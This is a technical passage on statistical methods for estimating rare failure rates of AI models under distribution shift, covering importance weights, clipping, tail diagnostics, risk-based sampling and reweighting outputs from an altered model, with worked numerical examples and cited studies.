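Almeida and colleagues' own method uses every prompt. It tests a candidate failure rate r by an imaginary series of bets against it, starting with a capital of 1. For each prompt in random order, the capital is multiplied by

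1 − ν(wY/B − r/B),

where ν is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier outcomes. If the true rate is r or higher, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The upper limit is the smallest r for which it does reach 40.

Each success in the example multiplies the capital by up to 1 + r/20. After 10,000 successes at full stakes, the capital would reach 40 if r = 0.74%. The five failures and the smaller early stakes raise the upper limit in the unlucky sample to about 0.79%.

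Almeida and colleagues found this method consistently less conservative than rejection sampling in their tests on fraud detection and image classification. It can be more conservative in the agentic example, because their rule stakes everything after a long run of successes, and a single agentic failure then wipes out nearly all of the capital. If two agentic prompts fail, the first a third of the way through, this method's upper limit is about 2.4%, compared with about 1.4% for rejection sampling.

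### Comparing the intervals

The table shows each method's nominal 95% interval for the unlucky sample and its coverage over repeated evaluations like the example. The weights are known throughout.

| Method | Unlucky sample | Coverage | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.005% to 0.076% | 87% | No |
| Log scale | 0.017% to 0.097% | 83% | No |
| Clopper–Pearson with weight-based n* | 0.001% to 0.25% | 73% | No |
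| Korn–Graubard | 0.013% to 0.094% | 85% | No |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.014% to 0.087% | 85% | No |
| Beta distribution for each cell | 0.04% to 0.77% | 95% | No |
| Gamma | 0.013% to 0.76% | 98% | Not proved |
| Exact bounds for each cell | 0.011% to 0.96% | Over 99% | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | Usually 0% to 0.74% | 98–99% | Yes |
| Betting (upper limit only) | Up to 0.79% | 100% | Yes |

The methods that include the true rate in the unlucky sample all have upper limits between 0.74% and 0.96%. These data can't support a much lower limit without further assumptions. A hundred agentic prompts without a failure are compatible with an agentic failure rate of 3.6%, which alone would add 0.72 percentage points to the deployment failure rate. More prompts of other kinds wouldn't change this, but 1,000 agentic prompts without a failure would reduce that contribution to about 0.07 points.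 Evaluation designs that make failures more common, covered later, also address the shortage of observed failures.

The exact bounds are the simplest choice with a guarantee for an evaluation with a few well-defined cells. The gamma interval is more practical with many cells, as long as no single weight is extreme.

### Adding the uncertainty of fitted weights

For the normal, log-scale and Korn–Graubard intervals, the evaluator can replace V̂ with the sandwich variance. This accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted weights but doesn't correct the undercoverage from rare failures. Empirical likelihood can account for the same uncertainty by including the classifier's estimating equations as extra conditions, but this doesn't correct the undercoverage either.

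The Beta method can easily be extended to include uncertainty in the deployment mix. The evaluator draws a new mix for each set of simulated failure rates. If 200 of 1,000 deployment prompts are agentic, the evaluator draws the agentic share from a Beta(201, 801) distribution. This raises the upper limit in the unlucky sample by less than 0.01 points, because the failure rate of agentic prompts is far more uncertain than their share.

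The exact bounds must reserve part of the allowed 2.5% error for uncertainty in the deployment mix. Splitting that error equally among the two failure rates and the agentic share gives upper limits of 4.7% for the agentic failure rate, 0.135% for the other failure rate and 23% for the agentic share. The combined upper limit is about 1.2%, up from 0.96%.

The same idea works for the gamma interval, rejection sampling and betting. The evaluator first finds a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability, then computes the upper limit for every member of the set and reports the largest limit. Almeida and colleagues instead estimate both the weights and the bound B from unlabeled data, and their guarantee holds only if those estimates are accurate.

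With logistic regression, the set of plausible weights comes from a confidence region for the coefficients. With a dozen coefficients, this set can include some very large weights, and the largest one strongly affects all three upper limits. If the classifier omits a relevant feature, the set may not contain the true weights, and the guarantee no longer holds.

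## Large weights and poor overlap

In the last section, agentic prompts had a weight of 20, and the evaluation set held a hundred of them. Overlap can be much worse. Suppose that 1% of deployment prompts are in a language that makes up only 1 in 100,000 prompts in the population from which the evaluation set was sampled. The model fails on 20% of prompts in this language and on 0.2% of all others. The deployment failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.398%. A prompt in the rare language has a weight of 1,000, and every other prompt has a weight of 0.99.

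About 90% of the time, an evaluation set of 10,000 prompts contains none in the rare language. All the weights are then equal, and the estimate is close to 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.045 percentage points and an interval of roughly 0.11% to 0.29%. About 2% of the time, the set contains a prompt in this language that the model fails. That one prompt raises the estimate to about 9.4% and the standard error to 8.3 points. Across repeated evaluations, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, nearly 30 times the standard error from a typical sample. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 4% of the time, even though the evaluator knows every weight exactly.

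Self-normalization keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% even when the sample includes an item with a very large weight. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives a ten-unit example in which one such unit moves the unnormalized estimate from 0.8 to about 10,000, although every outcome is 1. But self-normalization can't help in the far more common case where the heavily weighted item is missing from the sample.

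Weights can be large even when the two populations are similar overall. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, construct a target distribution that equals the source except for a small share θ, which is concentrated in a small region. The total variation distance between the two is at most θ, but the density ratio grows without limit as the region shrinks. The language example has the same structure, with θ at about 1%.

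### When the variance is infinite

As the first section mentioned, the weights can have infinite variance even if the two populations overlap everywhere. To find the exact condition in a simple case, suppose that a feature x is normally distributed with mean zero in both populations, with variance σ_p² in the evaluation population and σ_q² in deployment. The average squared weight is the integral of q(x)²/p(x), which is proportional to the integral of

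exp(−x²/σ_q² + x²/(2σ_p²)).

This is finite only if the exponent falls as x grows, which requires

σ_q² < 2σ_p².

Yao and Tikhonov (2026) use this condition in *Post-stratified importance sampling* to show that the variance becomes infinite once the deployment variance is twice the evaluation variance, which is a standard deviation only 41% larger.

If the two spreads are equal, a difference in means leaves the variance finite but can make it very large. When the means are δ standard deviations apart, the average squared weight is exp(δ²), so 10,000 prompts give an effective sample size of about 3,700 for δ = 1, 180 for δ = 2 and 1 for δ = 3. The exponents add across independent features, so a shift of only 0.4 standard deviations in each of 50 independent embedding dimensions leaves an effective sample size of about 3.

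The tail index k measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. For large t, the chance of a weight exceeding t falls roughly like t^(−1/k). The variance is finite if k is below 1/2, and the mean is finite if k is below 1. In the normal example with equal means, k = 1 − σ_p²/σ_q², so a deployment variance four times as large gives k = 0.75.

When the true variance is infinite, the sample variance is still finite but does not converge as prompts are added. At k = 0.75, the average squared weight in the sample typically grows tenfold with a hundredfold increase in prompts. Halving the estimate's error then takes about 16 times as many prompts, under the condition given earlier for heavy-tailed weights.

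When x is a cell label, the weights and the variance are always finite. But in the language example, 10,000 prompts are still far too few for the normal approximation to hold. When the variance is finite but very large, convergence to the normal distribution may be too slow to justify the usual interval. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) make the same point in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* about their weighted estimates of how changes to a search engine's advertising system would have performed.

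### Diagnostics

Three common diagnostics for large weights are the effective sample size, the largest weight's share of the total and the estimated tail index. Yao and Tikhonov trace the use of the largest share to Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018). For a failure rate, the largest share is approximately how much one failure on the prompt with that weight would raise the estimate, so it should be small compared with the failure rate, not just compared with 1. In the agentic example, the largest share is 0.2%, which is large compared with the failure rate of 0.44%.

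Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), a method by Vehtari and colleagues, estimates the tail index from the largest weights. With n weights, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest 3√n or 20% of them, whichever is fewer. For n = 10,000, that is the largest 300. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, is the estimated tail index. PSIS also smooths the tail by replacing these largest weights with values from the fitted curve. The usual warning threshold for k̂ is 0.7, although the variance is already infinite when the tail index is 0.5. Yao and Tikhonov describe these diagnostics as useful indicators of whether to trust an estimate at all, but none of them gives a calibrated interval.

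Estimates of a tail index are also rough. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) tested two other estimators of the same shape parameter on simulated data. With 10,000 observations, the Pickands estimator classified a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom) as light-tailed. The moment estimator separated heavy from light tails in every setting tested, but it couldn't reliably rank the heavy-tailed distributions by how heavy their tails were. A k̂ of 0.6 should therefore not be much more reassuring than one of 0.8.

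When the weights are fitted, the diagnostics depend on the fit as well as the overlap. A strong penalty on the classifier's coefficients shrinks the largest weights and can make k̂ look safe even when the true ratio has a heavy tail. Overfitting inflates the largest weights, which can make k̂ too high.

The most serious limitation is that all three diagnostics use only the weights of prompts in the evaluation set. In the language example, they show a problem only if a prompt in the rare language is sampled, in which case that prompt holds 9% of the total weight and the effective sample size drops to about 120. In the other 90% of evaluations, the interval almost certainly misses the true value, but the diagnostics show no problem. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000, the largest share is 0.01%, and there is no tail to fit.

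The deployment sample can show what the evaluation set lacks. Of 1,000 deployment prompts, about ten would be in the rare language, and comparing the two samples by language would show that these ten have no counterpart in the evaluation set. But even if all m deployment prompts have counterparts, the exact binomial limit from the last section still allows up to about 3.7/m of deployment to consist of kinds of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. For m = 1,000 that is 0.37%. If the model failed on all of these prompts, they alone would add almost as much to the failure rate as the entire rate in the two-cell example.

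### Clipping

The most common fix for large weights is to clip them. Wang and Goel replace every weight above a bound B with B, while Bottou and colleagues set weights above their bound R to zero. Both rules limit the influence of any single prompt, so the variance is finite and usually much smaller. They also introduce a bias that the variance formula doesn't include.

In the earlier agentic example, a sample with 2 agentic failures and 5 others gives an estimate equal to the true rate of 0.44% and an interval that extends up to 0.99%. Capping the weights at 5 reduces the agentic weight from 20 to 5, which lowers the self-normalized estimate to 0.165% and shrinks the interval to 0%–0.33%. Before cutting off negative values, the clipped interval is less than a third as wide as the original, but it excludes the true rate even in this typical sample. Over repeated evaluations, it covers the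 true rate about 18% of the time, compared with 87% without clipping. The clipped interval is centered on the failure rate of a population in which agentic prompts make up about 6% of traffic instead of 20%.

A larger bound reduces the bias but increases the variance. Bottou and colleagues report consistent results when they set the bound R to the fifth-largest weight in the sample, although they concede that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator should at least fix the bound before seeing the grades, because a bound chosen afterward can move the estimate below a release threshold.

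### Adding back the removed mass

Clipping is defensible if the interval allows for what it removed. Write w_B for the capped weight, min(w, B). The true rate splits into two parts,

μ = E_p[w_B f] + E_p[(w − w_B) f].

The evaluator can estimate the first part from the graded prompts. The second is unknown, but f lies between 0 and 1, so this part lies between zero and

Δ = E_p[w − w_B] = 1 − E_p[w_B],

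where the last step holds because the true weights average 1. Δ is the share of deployment that the capped weights no longer represent. It doesn't depend on the grades, and the evaluator can estimate it as 1 minus the average capped weight. The honest interval takes its lower limit from the usual interval for the first part, and its upper limit from the same interval plus Δ. Bottou and colleagues derive this result for weights set to zero, and add a margin for the sampling error in Δ.

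The calculation requires correctly scaled weights, so classifier weights must be multiplied by n/m. Self-normalized weights average 1 by construction, as do KLIEP weights on the prompts used in the fit, so the calculation cannot detect the missing mass with either.

In the language example, the bound works even when the evaluation set has no prompt in the rare language. The average weight is 0.99, so Δ is 1%. The estimate of the first part is 0.198%, with an interval of 0.11% to 0.29%. Adding Δ to the upper limit widens the interval to 0.11% to 1.29%, which contains the true rate of 0.398% in practically every repetition. If the evaluator doesn't know the language's share and finds 10 prompts in that language among 1,000 from deployment, the exact upper limit for the share is 1.83%, and the interval's upper limit rises to about 2.1%.

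For the agentic example, the result is much less useful. A cap of 5 removes 15% of deployment, so the upper limit is more than 15%, while the exact bounds for each cell gave 0.96% with no clipping. When failures are rare, the removed mass must be very small for the bound to be useful, because the calculation allows for the model failing on all of it. An evaluator who can justify a lower maximum M for the failure rate on the removed prompts can add M × Δ instead of Δ. With M = 5%, this adds 0.75 percentage points. But the justification must come from outside the evaluation, which has the least evidence about these prompts.

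Bottou and colleagues use the two parts of the interval to decide whether to change how they collect data. If most of the width comes from the sampling error of the clipped estimate, they advise collecting more data in the same way. If most of it comes from the removed mass, more data of the same kind won't help much, and the collection method has to change. They tried this on 22 million Bing search result pages, where they had randomly varied the thresholds for showing ads above the results. They predicted what would happen with thresholds about 18% lower, and the predictions closely matched measurements from separate traffic that used the lower thresholds. The part of the interval due to removed mass grew sharply once the hypothetical thresholds were outside the range used in the experiment.

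Those weights were known, but Wang and Goel cap fitted weights by using a version of least-squares importance fitting that searches only among ratios no larger than B. They study conformal prediction, where Δ limits the loss of coverage, and they make up for that loss by raising the target coverage by their estimate of Δ. Their guarantee no longer depends on how heavy the tail of the true ratio is, but it requires the fit to be accurate on average. The number of prompts they prove sufficient grows with the fourth power of one over the average weight error. An error of 0.001, about what is needed for a failure rate near 0.4%, gives 10¹² prompts before any constants. The true requirement is presumably much lower, but the theory doesn't yet support an interval for rare failures.

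### Tempering, relative ratios and narrower claims

Tempering raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. This multiplies the tail index by η, so taking square roots of weights with k = 0.75 and infinite variance gives weights with k = 0.375 and finite variance. The estimate then describes a population between the evaluation set and deployment. The overpenalized classifier in the two-cell example, which raised the estimate from 0.396% to 1.4%, amounts to tempering with η = 1/2. The bias is upward in that example because tempering leaves too much weight on the risky prompts. To account for tempering bias, the interval must therefore extend in both directions, by up to the total variation distance between the tempered mix and deployment, which is 10.5 percentage points in this case.

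Relative density ratios limit the weights in a smoother way. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, replace the evaluation density in the denominator by a mixture of the two densities:

r(x) = q(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)] = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α].

This ratio never exceeds 1/α, even where the ordinary ratio is infinite, and it is easier to estimate because it has no sharp peaks. It would be the correct weight if a share α of the graded prompts came from deployment. When the evaluation set is drawn only from p, weighting by r gives too little influence to the most underrepresented prompts.

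Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid this bias by fitting r, truncating it and converting it back to the ordinary ratio:

w = (1 − α)r / (1 − αr).

Converting r back to a weight magnifies errors when the weight is large. With α = 1/2, a true weight of 20 corresponds to r = 1.905, and a 1% error in r changes the recovered weight to 16.5 if r is too low or 25.3 if it is too high. The method also doesn't solve the problem of weights with infinite variance, since its convergence theory assumes that the ratio has a finite moment of order higher than 2.

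An evaluator can also report a failure rate only for the part of deployment that the evaluation set covers. With R = 5 in the agentic example, the evaluator would report a rate of 0.05% for the 80% of deployment that isn't agentic and no rate for the rest. The estimate is unbiased for this population, but readers have to know which prompts it includes. Recorded features, such as language or tool use, describe the population better than "fitted weight below 5", which is hard to recognize in use and changes when the classifier is refitted. The report should also give the excluded share, because otherwise readers will probably mistake 0.05% for the failure rate across all of deployment, which is almost nine times as high.

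The table compares these options for the typical sample, which has 2 agentic failures and 5 others. In every row except the last, coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true deployment rate of 0.44%.

| Weights | Estimate | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.44% | 0% to 0.99% | 87% |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 0.20% | 0% to 0.42% | 39% |
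| Capped at 5 | 0.17% | 0% to 0.33% | 18% |
| Tempered, η = 1/2 | 0.14% | 0.005% to 0.28% | 9% |
| Non-agentic prompts only | 0.05% | 0.006% to 0.095% | 87%, for non-agentic prompts |

Every fix for large weights that keeps the original estimation target gives a narrower interval with lower coverage. These fixes may still reduce the estimate's mean squared error, as many are designed to do, but that doesn't make their intervals trustworthy.

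### Experiments on coverage

Yao and Tikhonov measured coverage with exactly known weights. They drew 10,000 points from a 32-dimensional normal distribution, weighted them to match a wider normal distribution, and estimated the mean of the first coordinate. When the weights had a tail index of 0.25, standard self-normalized intervals, Pareto-smoothed intervals and their own method's intervals were all approximately calibrated. At 0.75, the standard and Pareto-smoothed intervals were severely overconfident, while their method's coverage stayed close to nominal. Smoothing the largest weights improved a score that penalizes both width and misses, but the intervals were still far from reliable.

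The new method, post-stratified importance sampling, stratifies prompts by their weight. Prompts with the same weight have the same average outcome in both populations, so the method fits a regression of the outcome on the weight. It then models the distribution of the weights, with a generalized Pareto tail, and averages the regression over that distribution. This lets it include weights larger than any in the sample. The interval reflects uncertainty in both the regression and the bulk of the weight distribution.

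The coverage test suits this method unusually well. By symmetry, the average of the first coordinate is zero at every value of the weight, and the regression described in the paper starts from a prior mean of zero, so it predicts the correct value even where there are no data. It would not have this advantage with a failure probability that rises with the weight. In a harder test of estimating a tail probability, the new method had lower error than the other two, but Yao and Tikhonov report no coverage for it. When the methods were applied to a model of basketball data, the sampled distribution missed most of the target, and all three remained biased. The theory also requires smooth densities that the analyst can compute, so it does not apply to topic cells, and it does not account for error in fitted weights.

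Guaranteed bounds avoid overconfidence but need a lot of data when the weights are large. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study an operator who wants to certify, from logged requests, that a new rule for choosing which language model answers each request will exceed a cost budget at most 1% or 5% of the time. An exceedance plays the part of a failure here, and the weights are known and never larger than W. With one rule and one budget, their upper limit is

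Ĝ + √(2σ̂²ℓ/n) + 7Wℓ/(3(n − 1)), with ℓ = log(2/δ),

where Ĝ is the unnormalized weighted exceedance rate, σ̂² the sample variance of its terms and δ the allowed error. The last term doesn't depend on the outcomes and protects against large weights that the sample happens to lack. For the agentic example, with W = 20 and δ = 2.5%, it is 2.0 percentage points, more than four times the true failure rate. For the language example, with W = 1,000, it exceeds 100 points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 10 million prompts.

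Bourigault and Bourigault prove that, for a family of problems with rarely logged actions, the required number of requests grows in proportion to W whatever method the operator uses. Their experiments on RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with results from five models, show similar growth. To certify a 5% exceedance limit 90% of the time, their bound needed about 1,900 logged requests at W = 5 and 8,600 at W = 25. For a 1% limit, it needed about 8,600 at W = 5 and 50,300 at W = 25.

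The "coverage cliffs" in the title are limits on what an operator can certify, not drops in the coverage of an interval. None of the valid methods in the main study certified an unsafe rule, and with too little data they returned no certificate. A naive version gave false certificates about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% because it ignored the search over many candidate rules and settings, not because of the size of the weights. An evaluator who tries several clipping bounds and reports the most favorable upper limit would have the same problem.

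Both the Pareto-smoothed and the post-stratified method rely on a fitted tail, and Huang and colleagues show what can happen when its shape is slightly wrong. They studied sums of random quantities rather than importance weights, and estimated the probability that a sum exceeds a high threshold when the analyst knows each quantity's distribution only from data. For a target probability near 1 in 100,000 and normally distributed quantities, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals covered the truth more than 90% of the time, even with 100 observations. For a heavy-tailed t distribution, coverage was far too low until there were 10 million observations, because a single huge value usually causes the rare event and resampling can't produce values larger than those already observed.

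They then added a generalized Pareto tail to each bootstrap sample, for a target probability of about 6 in 100 million. The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 30 repetitions for one of their fitting methods, probability-weighted moments.

| Observations | Tail fitted to the largest 5% | Tail fitted to the largest 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 83% |
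| 1,000,000 | 0% | 97% |

The t distribution follows the Pareto shape only in its far tail, so the curve fitted to the largest 5% of observations is biased. With 10,000 observations the intervals are wide enough to hide this bias, but with a million they shrink around the wrong value. An analyst with real data wouldn't know which cutoff was right. Huang and colleagues recommend using a tail-index estimate only to detect that the problem is heavy-tailed, then collecting a sample much larger than the number of quantities in the sum divided by the target probability. If that is impossible, they advise anyone using the estimate to allow for a substantial risk that it is too low.

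## Evaluation designs with known weights

Evaluators need fitted weights when someone else chose the evaluation prompts. An evaluator who draws prompts from deployment traffic can set the probability that each one enters the sample and record it. The weight is then known, so the interval needs no correction for a classifier's errors. Evaluators can also get known weights for outputs by sampling them from a version of the model that fails more often. Each output's weight is the original model's probability of writing it divided by the modified version's probability.

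### Sampling by a risk score

Pinterest uses such a design to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year. Let C_j be the number of views that item j received on a given day, and let Y_j be 1 if the item violates the policy. A safety model gives each item a risk score s_j, and the item's chance of selection on each draw is proportional to

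C_j^ν · (s_j^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the selection, and the small constant ε keeps a very low score from reducing an item's chance almost to zero. Pinterest draws n items, a language model labels them, and the estimate is

μ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the recorded selection probability. This is the self-normalized estimator with weights Cᵢ/pᵢ. For the variance, let rᵢ = (Cᵢ/pᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ̂), let r̄ be the average of the rᵢ, and let X̂ be the average weight. Then

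V̂ = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / [n(n − 1)X̂²].

The rᵢ sum to zero by the definition of μ̂, so V̂ is the fixed-weight variance multiplied by n/(n − 1). The fixed-weight formula was incomplete for fitted weights, but it is correct here because the evaluator knows every pᵢ and the day's log contains the whole population, so neither the weights nor the deployment mix adds noise.

The probabilities are exact only if the same item can be drawn more than once. Dobi and colleagues also support sampling without replacement, which requires approximating the chance that an item enters the sample. The approximation is accurate when the sample is a small part of the log.

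An AI lab could apply the design to a log of deployment prompts by scoring all of them using little compute, then running and grading the model on only the selected ones. This requires access to the log, which an outside evaluator may not have.

### More failures don't always mean more precision

Compared with sampling by views alone, the risk score raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. These factors are upper limits on how many times fewer labels are needed. When failures are rare, the increase equals the average of 1/w over deployment failures, where w is the weight scaled to average 1 over the sampling distribution, and the variance relative to random sampling is approximately the average of w over the same failures. The average of w is at least one divided by the average of 1/w and can be much more.

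The two-cell example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a lab has a very large log of deployment prompts and can grade 10,000 of them. It also has the flag from the section on doubly robust estimators, which marks 1% of ordinary prompts and half of the ordinary failures. In the last three designs of the next table, the lab draws a fixed number of prompts from each group.

| Design | Expected failures | Standard error (points) |
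|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 40 | 0.063 |
| Half ordinary, half risky | 510 | 0.063 |
| 88% ordinary, 12% risky | 138 | 0.050 |
| 7,750 unflagged ordinary, 740 flagged ordinary, 1,510 risky | 233 | 0.040 |

The half-and-half sample contains 13 times as many failures as a random sample but is no more precise, because most of its failures have tiny weights. The last design contains fewer than half as many failures, yet a random sample would need about 25,000 prompts to match its precision. The flag barely helped when used only to adjust the estimate, but it is far more useful for choosing which prompts to grade. Even so, about eight failures among the unflagged prompts account for 78% of the variance, so the lab would still need an interval suited to small counts.

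If flagged ordinary prompts failed no more often than the others, the last design would have a standard error of 0.052 points instead of 0.040, but the estimate would still average 0.396% over repeated samples. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Pinterest relies on this property when it updates its scoring model, checking that the estimates computed with the old and new scores agree within sampling error.

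The interval from a single sample can still be misleading if the score is bad enough. If a score gives agentic prompts a twentieth of the chance they would have in a random sample, each gets a weight of 20, as in the agentic example, where the usual interval undercovered even though every weight was exact. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare. They tested the design on a synthetic population of 300,000 items, with 500 repetitions at each sample size, but they report the spread of the estimates, not how often the intervals contained the true rate.

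### Adaptive sampling and defensive mixtures

An evaluator without a good risk score can learn where failures occur during the evaluation itself. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with school mathematics problems. Each problem comes from a template with slots for names and numbers, and each template has about 100,000 versions. The target is the failure rate over versions drawn uniformly at random. A failure means that the majority of several answers to the same question is wrong.

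The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method starts with uniform sampling, observes which slot values accompany failures, and raises their probabilities over ten rounds. This produces a sampling distribution Q, while the uniform distribution P remains the target. Each question's weight is P/Q, which the evaluator can compute exactly.

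Learning from early failures carries a risk, because Q may give almost no probability to a kind of question that fails but hasn't yet appeared. Kim and colleagues therefore use a defensive mixture, which draws a share λ of the questions from P and the rest from Q. The weight becomes

w = P / [(1 − λ)Q + λP].

This weight is at most 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 no question has a weight above 10. It is also at most 1/(1 − λ), or 1.11, times the original weight P/Q, so the protection raises the variance by at most about 11%. The formula is the same as for the relative density ratio, but here a share λ of the questions actually comes from the target, so the weight is correct.

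In the agentic example, a mixture with λ = 0.1 would supply about 200 agentic prompts out of 10,000 even if Q gave them zero probability. The chance of seeing no agentic failure would fall from 13% to about 2%.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. In all other settings it was at most about 17, and in a few there was none. Kim and colleagues describe the error rates they estimate as roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, which is three to four nines of accuracy rather than the "five nines" (99.999%) in the title. Where there were no failures in a million questions, they report an exact upper limit of 0.00053% on the error rate.

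To check interval coverage, they also computed 100 nominal 99% intervals from independent samples for each setting and compared them with a reference rate based on a billion draws from stored answers. But they report only settings in which 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the reference rate. A setting with a true coverage of 97% would pass this filter about 42% of the time, and one with 95% about 12%. The reported savings therefore show what the method can achieve when its intervals work, but not how often they fail. In a real evaluation the true rate is unknown, so the evaluator can't discard the settings with poor coverage.

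### Sampling outputs from an altered model

The designs so far varied the prompts, but a model can also give different outputs to the same prompt, and some failures occur only once in thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

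To estimate such probabilities with fewer outputs, the evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, and both versions can compute it for the same text y. The weight is

w(y) = P_original(y) / P_altered(y),

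and the estimated failure probability is the average of w(y) over the k sampled outputs, counting non-failures as zero. The altered model's probability cancels just as p(x) did in the first section, so the estimate is unbiased if the altered model can write every failure that the original can.

Suppose the original fails on a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, while the altered version fails 20% of the time and makes every failing text 2,000 times as likely. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0005. A sample of 500 outputs from the altered version contains about 100 failures, so the estimate of the original's failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Sampling directly from the original would need 1.25 million outputs for the same precision.

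The evaluator usually chooses the altered version by testing several candidates, so the sampling distribution is fitted to data. The weights are still exact, because both probabilities in the ratio are known once the altered version is fixed. With a classifier, the fit estimates an unknown density ratio, and any error in it becomes an error in the weights. Here, a poor choice of altered version changes the weights but doesn't make them wrong. The variance therefore has no term for fitting, provided that the evaluator draws new outputs after making the choice. If the sampling distribution keeps changing, the weight for each output must use the probability that applied when that output was drawn.

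The computed probabilities must also match how the software generates text, including the temperature setting and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. They can fail to match in practice, as in Landesberg and Narayan's study, where the weights were unequal even though the configuration was identical.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They compare 500 or 1,000 weighted outputs with 10,000 direct ones. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the direct sample contains one failure on average. A single failure is compatible with any rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so agreement with it is weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the direct sample had no failures. At this rate, 37% of direct samples would have none, and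 the estimates from the rest would be about 1.6 times too high on average. They compare point estimates and don't test interval coverage.

### Failures that the altered model rarely writes

An altered model can fail often and still rarely produce some of the failures that matter. Suppose the original model fails on a prompt in two ways, the first with probability 6 in 100,000 and the second with probability 4 in 100,000. The altered model produces the first kind of failure in 20% of its outputs but the second in only 1 in 100,000. A failure of the second kind has a weight of 4.

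In 99.5% of samples of 500 outputs, the second kind doesn't appear. The estimate is then about 0.6 in 10,000, and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71, which excludes the true rate of 1. In the other 0.5%, a single output of that kind raises the estimate to about 80 in 10,000. The average estimate over all samples is correct, but the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate less than 1% of the time. A typical sample contains a hundred failures with equal weights, so the problem can't be detected from the sample alone.

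A defensive mixture helps much less here than it did for agentic prompts. If half of the outputs came from the original model, no weight could exceed 2, but the chance of seeing the second kind of failure in 500 outputs would rise only from 0.5% to 1.2%. A modest share of random draws was enough to find agentic prompts because they were common in deployment, but the second kind of failure is rare in the original model itself.

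Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz observed this problem in code written by versions of the model Qwen3-8B (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). For each target, they weighted 1,024 outputs of an altered version and compared the result with a direct count from a much larger sample. The table below gives six of their twelve results for whole functions. Its second column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the altered version's failures.

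| Direct rate, per 10,000 | Share also found by the altered version | Weighted estimate ÷ direct rate | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.008 to 0.020 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 11 | 0.19 to 52 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.33 |
| 1.9 | 97% | 1.08 | 0.58 to 1.91 |
| 72 | 100% | 0.94 | 0.66 to 1.36 |

In the first row, the estimate is about 80 times too low, with a narrow interval. In the second, the sample happened to include one rare failure, which made the estimate 11 times too high. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which Reichherzer and colleagues note can't account for forms of failure absent from the sample. Ten of the twelve intervals include the direct count, but one sample per target is too few to test coverage. An evaluator couldn't compute the second column without the large direct sample that the method is meant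 to replace.

Making failures even more common can make the problem worse. In a separate experiment on short expressions, a more strongly altered version was still typically off by a factor of only 1.33, but it underestimated one target by a factor of 283. The new sample was missing the text that had supplied 99% of the estimate for this target under a milder alteration.

Reichherzer and colleagues therefore prefer an estimate that doesn't reweight the outputs. They measure the failure rate in the altered version and use the probabilities of the sampled failures to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes between versions. They then extrapolate in a straight line back to the original. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. For the twelve whole-function targets, extrapolation avoided the worst errors of weighting, but five of its intervals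 excluded the direct count, compared with two for weighting. Some bias remains when the logarithm of the rate doesn't change linearly, and the interval doesn't account for it.

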